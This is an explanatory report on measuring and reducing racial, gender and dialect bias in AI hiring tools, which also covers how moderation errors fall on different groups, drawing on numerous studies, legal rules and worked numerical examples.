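The direction of a model's bias can depend on what it is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on the same résumés, models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them. A model may treat a salary question as a prediction, and women do earn less on average, but treat an interview decision as a judgment of merit. An employer that uses one model for both tasks should test it on both.

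The direction of a model's racial bias can also differ between women and men. In An and colleagues' data, Black women scored 0.16 points above white women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below white men. A researcher who used only women's names would therefore conclude that the model favoured Black candidates and miss its bias against Black men. Black candidates overall scored an average of only 0.07 points below white candidates, so a test that ignored sex could miss both effects.

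A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran later looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it. After adding more rankings, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 of a rank for Black names. Their prompts allowed ties, however, so the result might differ if a model had to put every candidate in order.

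The rest of the prompt seems to affect the size of a gap more than its direction. Company details created large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's test, but always in favour of the same groups. The occupation may matter too. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, with the greatest bias in healthcare. An employer cannot assume that a result for one job or model applies to another.

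### Dialect

A model that treats Black and white names equally may still respond to how people write. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with tweets in African American English and Standardized American English. One set contained pairs with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured how strongly each model associated the writer with 84 occupations.

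All the models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, were less likely to associate writers of African American English with a job at all. They associated these writers least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. More prestigious occupations tended to have weaker associations with the dialect, although this relationship explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige. Tests with Appalachian English and text full of errors suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain the negative stereotypes.

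GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, a common form of safety training, and GPT-3 was not. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably, but its associations with the dialect were no better. If developers train and test models mainly on explicit mentions of race, they may correct those answers and leave the response to dialect unchanged. A test that finds no bias when only the names change is then poor evidence about how the model treats dialect.

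Hofmann and colleagues did not use résumés or real vacancies, and the models they tested are now old. But *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found a similar problem in 19 newer models. All of them rated writers of African American English as less hireable, 14 of them significantly so. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew when models compared two texts directly. Ranking candidates may therefore affect dialect bias more than name bias.

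Most résumés show little dialect because they consist largely of job titles and short phrases. Dialect bias is a greater risk when a tool reads cover letters, answers to open questions, interview transcripts or social media posts. An auditor can test the tool by writing each text in two dialects, keeping the facts the same, and asking speakers of both to check that the meaning has not changed.

### Résumés that a model wrote

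Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and an employer's model may choose these over résumés written by people. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, shown in random order.

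The larger models chose their own summaries far more often than the alternatives. Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models after controlling for writing quality. They define bias as the chance that a model chooses its own text minus the chance that it chooses the other, so a bias of 82% means that a model chose its own summary in 91% of pairs. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

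These figures probably overstate the advantage in ordinary screening, because the models saw only the summaries, not the jobs and qualifications below them. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, measured how much the rest of the application matters. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points. For comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored about 2.25 points higher than the weaker half on their CVs alone.

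A small advantage can still decide who gets an interview. In the worst combination of models, the choice of writing tool pushed about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones. The two small models an applicant could run free on a laptop did worst, so people who cannot pay for a better one may be at a disadvantage. The evaluators' preference for their own letters ranged from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to essentially none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

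Pagan and colleagues did not include human-written letters, so their study cannot show how much an applicant loses by writing without AI. An employer could measure this by scoring each complete application twice, once with a human-written letter and once with an AI-written one. The choice of writing tool is not a protected characteristic like race or sex, but a preference for AI-written text could become a proxy for age if older applicants use these tools less.

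### What the test leaves out

Matched résumés can show that a model treats two equally qualified people differently, but they cannot detect a criterion that applies equally to everyone and still harms one group. Suppose a tool passes 50% of applicants without a career gap and 10% of those with one, whatever their sex. The man and the woman in each matched pair get the same result because they have the same work history. But if 40% of the women who apply and 10% of the men have a career gap, 34% of women and 46% of men pass, an impact ratio of 0.74. Finding this disparity requires either the employer's decision records or a separate test of the criterion combined with data on real applicants.

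Age is hard to test with matched résumés. The studies of names above did not vary it, although it is the basis of the collective action against Workday. Changing an applicant's graduation year from 2015 to 1985 adds 30 years to the period after graduation. The auditor can fill those years with jobs, which gives the older candidate more experience, or leave them blank, which gives that candidate a long gap. One solution is to give both candidates the same recent jobs and add a line saying that earlier experience is available on request. Another is to change only the birth date, if the application form asks for one.

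Recruiters may also correct the model's bias or copy it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and Caliskan in which people followed a biased system's choices up to 90% of the time. If recruiters do the same in practice, human review gives little protection against the model's bias.

A test of a public chatbot also leaves out the employer's settings, which may include removing names before scoring. The most useful matched test therefore runs in the employer's own system, on a closed copy of a real vacancy with the same model version and requirements. Employers can run this test before they turn on a feature and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.

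## Why hiring models are biased and what reduces it

In matched-résumé tests, some models favoured white men, some favoured Black and female candidates, and others showed no clear preference. A single cause cannot explain all of these results, and a remedy for one cause may not reduce bias that comes from another.

### Where the bias comes from

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known case of a model that learned bias from past hiring. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports, citing five unnamed people who knew the project, that a team began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its programs learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the tool did not rate applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral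 way. It marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. It could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways, and it had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The tool also returned results almost at random, so it may have been of little use even without the bias.

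A model that learns from past decisions to hire or reject becomes biased against women when its *labels*, the recorded outcomes it learns to predict, were unfair to them. A shortage of women in the data is not enough to make it mark women down. If Amazon had hired 5% of the men and 5% of equally experienced women, the word "women's" would not have helped the model predict who got the job. But a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce, as Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union.

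A language model can pick up bias without being trained on hiring decisions. Some names and dialects appear more often beside certain occupations in its training text, and a model that predicts text well will learn those associations. This is a plausible cause of the preference for white names that Wilson and Caliskan found in embedding models, and of the link that Hofmann and colleagues found between African American English and less prestigious jobs.

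Either kind of bias can persist even when a résumé does not state the applicant's race or sex, because other details can act as proxies for them. Amazon's tool reportedly used women's colleges this way.

Later training and prompts can also push a model too far in the other direction. Gao and colleagues found that models which favoured Black names tended to favour women too. The two preferences could share a cause such as safety training, but the researchers inferred this from the models' results and release dates, without access to training records. The effect varies even among one company's models. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model favoured Black candidates by 3.0 percentage points, while its larger Llama 3.3 showed no significant racial gap.

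### What remains when the name is gone

Removing names stops a model from reacting to the name itself, whether the reaction comes from past decisions, general text or overcorrection. It does not remove the proxies or fix labels assigned by people who could see the names.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, may have had this problem with its labels. In September 2021 it hid names and photos from the recruiters who search its database of CVs. In 2023 it added a model that recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers studied 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled over the next 27 months. A woman's chance of appearing near the top of the model's list was 0.70 times a man's. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from the period when recruiters still saw names and photos. The mix of vacancies could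 also explain the gap, because the ratio compares the list with every CV available online, including those of people in unrelated occupations.

Suppose an employer deletes the names from 1,000 applications, including 300 from women and 100 from Black applicants. Three details remain on some of the résumés.

| Detail | Applicants who list it | What a model could infer | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|---|
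| Treasurer of a women's engineering society | 30 women, 1 man | 97% chance of a woman | "Treasurer of an engineering society" |
| Degree from a historically Black college | 10 Black applicants, 3 others | 77% chance of a Black applicant | Subject and grade only |
| Three-year career gap | 120 women, 70 men | 63% chance of a woman | Total years of relevant experience |

The edit to the society removes almost nothing that helps the applicant, because the office she held is still listed. Hiding the college is a harder choice, since an employer may have a good reason to consider where someone studied. It could also hurt the applicant, because the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured graduates of historically Black colleges.

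Career gaps can put women at a disadvantage even if the model cannot identify which applicants are women. *BiasLab* found that language models lean consistently to one side on employment gaps, so an employer should not expect a neutral judgment by default. Hiding employment dates is sensible if gaps do not predict job performance, and the employer needs evidence that they do before letting the model count them.

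Leaving out protected characteristics can make a model less accurate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built a simple hiring model to predict who would do well at adding numbers for five minutes. Its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5% when they removed gender and nationality. The model learned from only 528 people and had no separate test set, so the true loss is uncertain. An American employer could not defend using an applicant's sex as a predictor, however much accuracy it added.

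An employer that hides names from the model should still keep them in a separate file for audits, or better, keep applicants' own answers about race and sex there. Jobindex had stopped asking new jobseekers for their gender, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names. Their method classified 94.5% of people, almost always correctly. Gender is easy to infer from Danish first names, but race and age are much harder to infer.

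### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction not to discriminate is easy to add, and it might lead the model to suppress associations learned from general text. It seems to work in short prompts, but Karvonen and Marks found that it failed when the prompt also described the employer.

The study tested four instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. With the brief reminder and Meta's company description in the prompt, GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by only 1.3 percentage points, but Mistral Small 24B favoured them by 14.4. Another instruction explicitly banned favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them. It cut Mistral's gap to 4.1 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a gap of 10.8. Each result comes from roughly 110 to 120 résumés, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the differences between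 models here are much larger.

No instruction worked best for every model, so an employer cannot assume that one that succeeded elsewhere will work for its own. Every run included one of the four instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether they reduced the gap, had no effect or helped cause it. If a model already overcorrects, a reminder about discrimination might make it overcorrect more. An employer can check by running matched résumés through its own system with and without the instruction.

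### Better criteria and better labels

A model that gives one overall verdict can easily base it on vague impressions. The employer can instead list the job's requirements, have the model check each one and quote the résumé line that supports it, and use an ordinary program to add up the points. For a bookkeeper, the list might include two years of payroll work and experience with a particular accounting package, but not "fits our culture". This should limit the influence of general associations and make mistakes easier to find.

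Structured criteria are promising but still need testing on language models. In most of the matched-résumé tests, the models gave an overall score or decision, so the results do not show how much a checklist would help. A checklist can also contain an unfair item. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). "No career gap longer than a year" is a clear criterion that may fail this test.

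Rebalancing the training data is a remedy for unfair labels. Suppose an employer's records cover 800 men, of whom it hired 160, and 200 women, of whom it hired 20. The hiring rates are 20% and 10%. Adding three copies of each woman's record would bring the number of women's records to 800, but their hiring rate would still be 10%. Changing the weights of the records works better. If each hired woman's record has a weight of 1.8 and each rejected woman's a weight of about 0.91, the women's weighted hiring rate rises to 18%, the overall rate. Weighting hired men slightly less and rejected men slightly more lowers the men's rate to 18% too.

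This removes the link between sex and hiring in the data as a whole, but a model could still find one within a particular job. It also assumes that the two groups should have been hired at equal rates, which may be wrong if they applied for different jobs. Protecting several characteristics at once is harder because each combination contains fewer people. Gaudeul and colleagues tried a standard bias-mitigation toolkit but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they removed both inputs.

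### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity while it processed a résumé. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Race and sex often correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. The edit moves every activation to a neutral point along those directions.

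1. The researchers give the model short invented texts in which the people are Black or white, and average its activations for each group at each layer.
2. They subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its usual spread, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. They measure how far each group's average lies along *u* and take the midpoint, *b*.
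4. When the model reads a real résumé, they replace each activation *v* with v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the position of *v* along *u*. They do the same for sex.

Suppose the average activation along the race direction is 4 for white people and 2 for Black people. The midpoint is 3. If a word on a résumé produces an activation of 2.4 along that direction, the edit adds 0.6. If another word produces 3.7, the edit subtracts 0.7. Both end up at 3, and the edit doesn't change the activations in other directions.

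The table gives the gap in interview rates averaged across the four anti-bias instructions, calculated from the paper's results with Meta's company description. A positive gap means a higher interview rate for Black candidates than for white candidates, or for graduates of historically Black colleges than for graduates of the other colleges. The interview rates in the last column come from the test with names.

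| Model | Gap from names, before → after | Gap from colleges, before → after | Share of candidates accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 53.5% → 67.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 39.7% → 32.9% |

The college results are especially useful because those résumés had no names. The researchers had found the race direction using different texts, but the edit still reduced the models' response to Howard and Morehouse. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, and that the edit can reduce bias from some proxies as well as from general associations and overcorrection. It would not help if a model penalises a career gap in itself, rather than as a proxy.

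Some errors are larger than the averages. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured graduates of Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points. The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Gemma 3 12B accepted about 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 67% of both afterwards. Removing the racial gap can't by itself explain why both rates rose. Mistral accepted about 34% of white candidates and 46% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 33% of both afterwards, so it became equal by accepting fewer Black candidates. An employer would have to reset its cutoff after such an edit and check that the model still picks suitable people.

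Three of the models lost about one percentage point or less on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but Gemma 3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. A cruder edit, which set the race and sex directions to zero, made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers.

An employer can make this edit only if it has access to the model's internal activity. With a commercial model accessed over the internet, it would have to ask the supplier to make the edit. The experiment covered race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), but not age or disability, two of the characteristics at issue in Derek Mobley's case.

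### Human review as a safeguard

Employers often answer concerns about biased software by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protects against bias. The study recruited 575 people online in the United States, and each did four rounds of résumé screening for jobs that paid either about $30,000 to $35,000 or $110,000 to $135,000. The results cover the 528 people whose data were usable.

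In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to choose more people from one group than from the other. The first round had no AI recommendations. The later rounds came in random order, with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real embedding models ranked similar résumés, and also tested the reverse bias.

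The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates than non-white ones, as estimated from 1,526 usable rounds.

| AI recommendations | Higher-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

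When the system was moderately biased, favouring one group about three-quarters of the time, people followed its recommendations almost exactly. They resisted only slightly when the recommendations were completely one-sided.

Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI made a clear difference to the effect. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when a one-sided system matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognised the bias that matched stereotypes because it was familiar, and missed the other kind. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. These participants tended to make choices that were about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons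 was statistically significant, so the result justifies further research but not yet buying such training.

The study's design probably exaggerates how closely recruiters follow AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to overrule the system. Most participants were also not professional recruiters.

Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants and earned more if they chose well. Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, but the advice still affected the outcome. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI, but discriminated against women when they used a system that favoured men, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were just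 as likely to follow this system as one that ignored gender and nationality. The fairer system removed the gender bias from their choices but not the nationality bias.

When Jobindex's recruiters ignored the model's recommendations, a woman's chance of hearing from them was 0.81 times a man's. When they looked at the recommendations first, it was 0.85. Both ratios were closer to equal than the 0.70 for the model's own top candidates. The ratio was highest, at 0.88, when recruiters looked at the list and then searched for candidates themselves. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs may have differed. Still, this is evidence from real work that human review can help when people look for candidates the system did not suggest.

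Reading the model's reasons is a weaker safeguard. Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. The model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing transferable military and technical skills, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing in part his military background and dated résumé. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable. Reviewers need to compare pairs or groups of decisions to notice the problem.

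### What US law allows an employer to change

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), forbids employers to adjust applicants' scores on employment tests, set separate cutoffs or otherwise change the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out what would be the quickest way to close a gap, giving one group extra points or a lower pass mark. If a tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants at a cutoff of 80, the employer cannot lower the cutoff to 74 for Black applicants only. The employer can lower the cutoff for everyone or replace the test.

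Congress added this rule in 1991 with conventional tests in mind, and its wording doesn't make clear whether it allows some newer ways of reducing bias. Deleting names is easy to defend because it treats every applicant alike and takes race out of the decision. Karvonen and Marks's edit can be defended the same way, but an opponent could argue that it alters results on the basis of race because it changes the model's activations more for some applicants than for others. Reweighting old records by sex changes the model before anyone applies, but it also uses sex to decide how much each record counts. An employer should get legal advice before editing activations or reweighting records.

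A safer course is to look for a less discriminatory alternative before the tool goes into use. A developer can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. Suppose one model predicts job performance correctly for 80.0% of past employees and has an impact ratio of 0.70, while another is correct for 79.6% and has a ratio of 0.86. The second model makes four fewer correct predictions per 1,000 people but greatly reduces the disparity. The developer uses data on race and sex to compare the models, but the chosen model scores every applicant by the same rule.

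The timing matters because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones. An employer that compares models on old data does not take a passing result away from any applicant.

Federal guidelines from 1978 tell employers to consider suitable alternatives, but the EEOC may soon withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination, which appear to be the same ones. Withdrawal would remove practical advice and the four-fifths guideline, but people could still challenge an employer that refuses a less discriminatory alternative, because that right comes from the statute.

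### Fairer than a recruiter, but the same everywhere

Bias in hiring models does not by itself justify going back to recruiters working alone. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4 mini, whereas large employers in the earlier field experiment favoured white applicants by 1.6 points. The comparison is imperfect, because the model read short profiles under a simple prompt, while the employers received fictitious applications during their ordinary hiring. The stronger argument is that an employer can test a model on thousands of matched résumés before it affects anyone, repair it and test it again, which it cannot do with a recruiter.

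The human decisions that a model is compared with also vary in how biased they are. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed no significant racial preference without AI, and Jobindex's recruiters chose more evenly between men and women than its model did. So an employer needs to compare the model with its own recruiters on its own vacancies.

When several employers use the same hiring model, it can reject the same qualified people at all of them, and a comparison of applicants at one employer cannot reveal this. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which rejects half of all qualified applicants and interviews the rest. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in two. Qualified applicants average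 five interviews in both cases, but with the shared model half of them get ten and the other half get none. This can happen even if the model treats every racial group equally, for example because it misreads an unusual career.

Real employers fall between these extremes. Human recruiters often share the same prejudices, so their decisions are not independent either. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's AI screening software, but one model does not necessarily judge all their applicants. Employers set their own requirements, and Workday says most of the employers in the Mobley plaintiffs' declarations had not enabled any of the challenged features.

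An employer can't see whether the applicants it rejects are also rejected everywhere else, but a large vendor often can. The vendor could count the applicants who met the minimum requirements at ten or more employers and received a low grade from all of them, then have people review a sample of those applications. If the grades are wrong, the vendor can correct the model for all its customers.

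## Measuring whether moderation errors fall more heavily on some groups

A moderation system can remove a post that the rules permit, or leave up a post that breaks them. Both errors can harm the same people. For example, a platform might delete a gay man's post about his own life because it contains the word "gay", and miss a coded insult about gay people because it doesn't use that word.

An audit therefore has to look at who writes a post, whom it mentions and whom it attacks. Software that gives high abuse scores to a dialect harms the people who write in it. If the software treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse, it harms anyone who writes about Muslims, including people who are objecting to anti-Muslim abuse. Abuse that the software misses harms the people it targets.

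### A day of a million posts

Suppose users publish a million posts in a day, 100,000 of them in a minority dialect. Among both the dialect posts and the rest, 1% break the rules, and the system catches 90% of those. It wrongly removes 2% of the permitted dialect posts but 1% of the other permitted posts.

| | Most users | Dialect group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Violating posts removed | 8,100 | 900 |
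| Violating posts left up | 900 | 100 |
| Permitted posts removed | 8,910 | 1,980 |
| Permitted posts left up | 882,090 | 97,020 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 48% | 31% |

The last row is the system's *precision*. It is low for both groups because there are 99 permitted posts for every violating one, so even a small error rate produces thousands of wrong removals. The dialect group writes 10% of the posts but has 18% of the wrong removals. Overall precision is 45%, so a platform that published only that figure would hide most of the gap between the groups.

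Precision can differ between groups even when the software treats their permitted posts the same way. Suppose the system wrongly removed 1% of permitted posts in both groups, but only 0.5% of the dialect group's posts broke the rules. It would remove 450 of the group's violating posts and 995 permitted ones. Precision would again be 31%, this time because the group breaks the rules less often. An auditor also needs each group's false positive rate to tell whether the software treats permitted posts differently.

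Missed abuse is harder to measure than wrong removals. A random sample of 300 of the dialect group's removed posts would contain about 206 permitted ones, enough for a fair estimate, but a random sample of 1,000 posts that stayed up would contain about one violating post. Auditors can find more violations by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

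### Templates, functional tests and real posts

The easiest test uses sentence templates. The auditor writes "My neighbour is a ___ man who teaches maths", fills the gap with "gay", "straight", "Muslim" or "Christian", and compares the scores. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the sentence breaks a rule, because the score should barely change. The method works only if swapping the word doesn't change the rest of the meaning. It wouldn't work for "The registrar refused to marry the gay couple", which describes possible discrimination, because the same sentence about a straight couple describes something odd. Templates therefore tend to be short and simple, unlike many real posts.

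*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a more varied set of 29 functional tests, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Each test covers one ability. Some cases express hate through slurs or profanity, and others look similar but are harmless, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. A model that only recognises offensive words will fail the harmless cases, so its HateCheck results show why it makes errors, which an average accuracy score would not.

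*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten other languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. A model could therefore pass every test in one of those languages and still remove posts containing reclaimed slurs.

Other tests vary the apparent author. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and checked whether language models changed their verdict on whether the text was hateful. The models sometimes did, more often for some ethnicities than others, and larger models did so less often. An auditor who repeats this test should count changes in each direction separately, because a change from "harmless" to "hateful" would get the author's post removed, while the opposite change would leave abuse online.

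Measuring how often errors happen on a real platform, which none of these tests can do, requires a random sample of real posts labelled by people who understand them. If the posts are in a dialect, the labellers should include people who speak it. Several people should label each post under the same written rules, and the auditor should report how often they disagree. Sampling only posts that contain insults would exaggerate the error rate, because most posts contain none.

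### Five commercial services

A website without its own classifier can send each comment to a commercial service and get back a score. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services in 2024 with over five million queries. They used four collections of sentences that people had already labelled, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences. The table gives the results for two of them: Civil Comments, which contains long and mostly explicit comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

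| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implied: harmless flagged | Implied: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

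Every service missed a larger share of the implied hate. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, which helps explain how they could both miss hate against a group and flag harmless sentences about it. In one of the other collections, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

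Hartmann and colleagues also ran a template test, replacing terms for a minority with terms for the corresponding majority. Terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a removal threshold of 0.5, this increase is enough to remove a harmless sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.3. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly, so the services did not treat every minority more harshly.

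The choice of test affected which service looked fairest. Amazon's service was among the most accurate overall, but it showed the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms in the template test. OpenAI's seemed the least biased in that test. Google's service wrongly flagged many sentences about Muslims, but the template test did not show the large bias against them that the researchers expected, so a customer who ran only that test would have missed the problem. The researchers suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors.

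Part of the error comes from the threshold, the score above which a sentence is flagged. On a collection of mostly machine-written sentences, Perspective flagged only 1% of the harmless ones but missed 75% of the hateful ones. It scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate but also flagged more harmless sentences. Customers usually set the threshold themselves, so two websites using the same service can have very different error rates.

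The labels were also not fully reliable. The researchers reread a sample of about 2,000 apparent errors and recorded explanations for them. Depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the explanations for wrong flags were that the sentence was hateful after all. Small differences between groups in such data may therefore come from labeling errors. The gaps for Google's service are too large to explain this way, although Google may have changed the product since 2024.

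### When models disagree

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: two models each from OpenAI and Mistral, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. The test used 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups, which were referred to by both neutral names and slurs. The systems often classified the same sentence differently, and the differences were systematic because each system had its own threshold for calling a sentence hateful. Lelkes told the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, that the inconsistencies were especially pronounced for some demographic groups.

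If one model flags a sentence and another does not, at least one of them is wrong under any single rule, but comparing them does not show which, so disagreement cannot be used to measure error. The models may also have learned different definitions of hate, and might agree more if a platform gave them its own rules.

The result matters most when a platform changes models. Suppose the old and new models each flag 5% of posts, but the new one flags fewer posts about disability and more about religion. The total number of removals stays the same, so someone watching only the total wouldn't notice that religious users were losing more posts. A platform can detect this before the change by running both models on the same posts and comparing the results for each group.

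### A full day of tweets

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit based on real posts, covers Twitter before its sale in late 2022. It drew samples in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct.

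Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter hadn't removed all of the missing 20%, because users also delete their own tweets, and harmless tweets had disappeared almost as often. Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted hateful tweets. It was clearly able to act on other material, since scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones.

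The study found no clear difference in removal between languages, but hateful tweets were so rare that the test could have detected only a large one. On the same tweets, current detection software performed worst in the non-European languages, and worse in English than in several other European languages. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate only by flagging a great many harmless tweets as well.

Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which makes fully automated moderation risky even with a good classifier. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the 3.2% that the best older classifiers scored highest. Based on those averages, a platform that automatically removed the top 3.2% would delete roughly 21 harmless tweets for each hateful one. Many of the highest-scoring harmless tweets were rude but didn't attack a protected group.

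Tonneau and colleagues also simulated how much exposure to hate the reported number of Twitter moderators could have prevented if software had chosen the tweets they reviewed. About 1,000 moderators would have protected German readers well, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. At the reported staffing, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively unmoderated". These estimates rest on cautious assumptions about the moderators' workload. They compare languages, so they cannot show whether speakers of one Arabic dialect fared worse than speakers of another.

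### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to carry it out. BSR had access to internal data and published its findings in September 2022.

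BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had probably left up more violating content in Hebrew, though both errors occurred in both languages. BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff meant to harm either group, but it found unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

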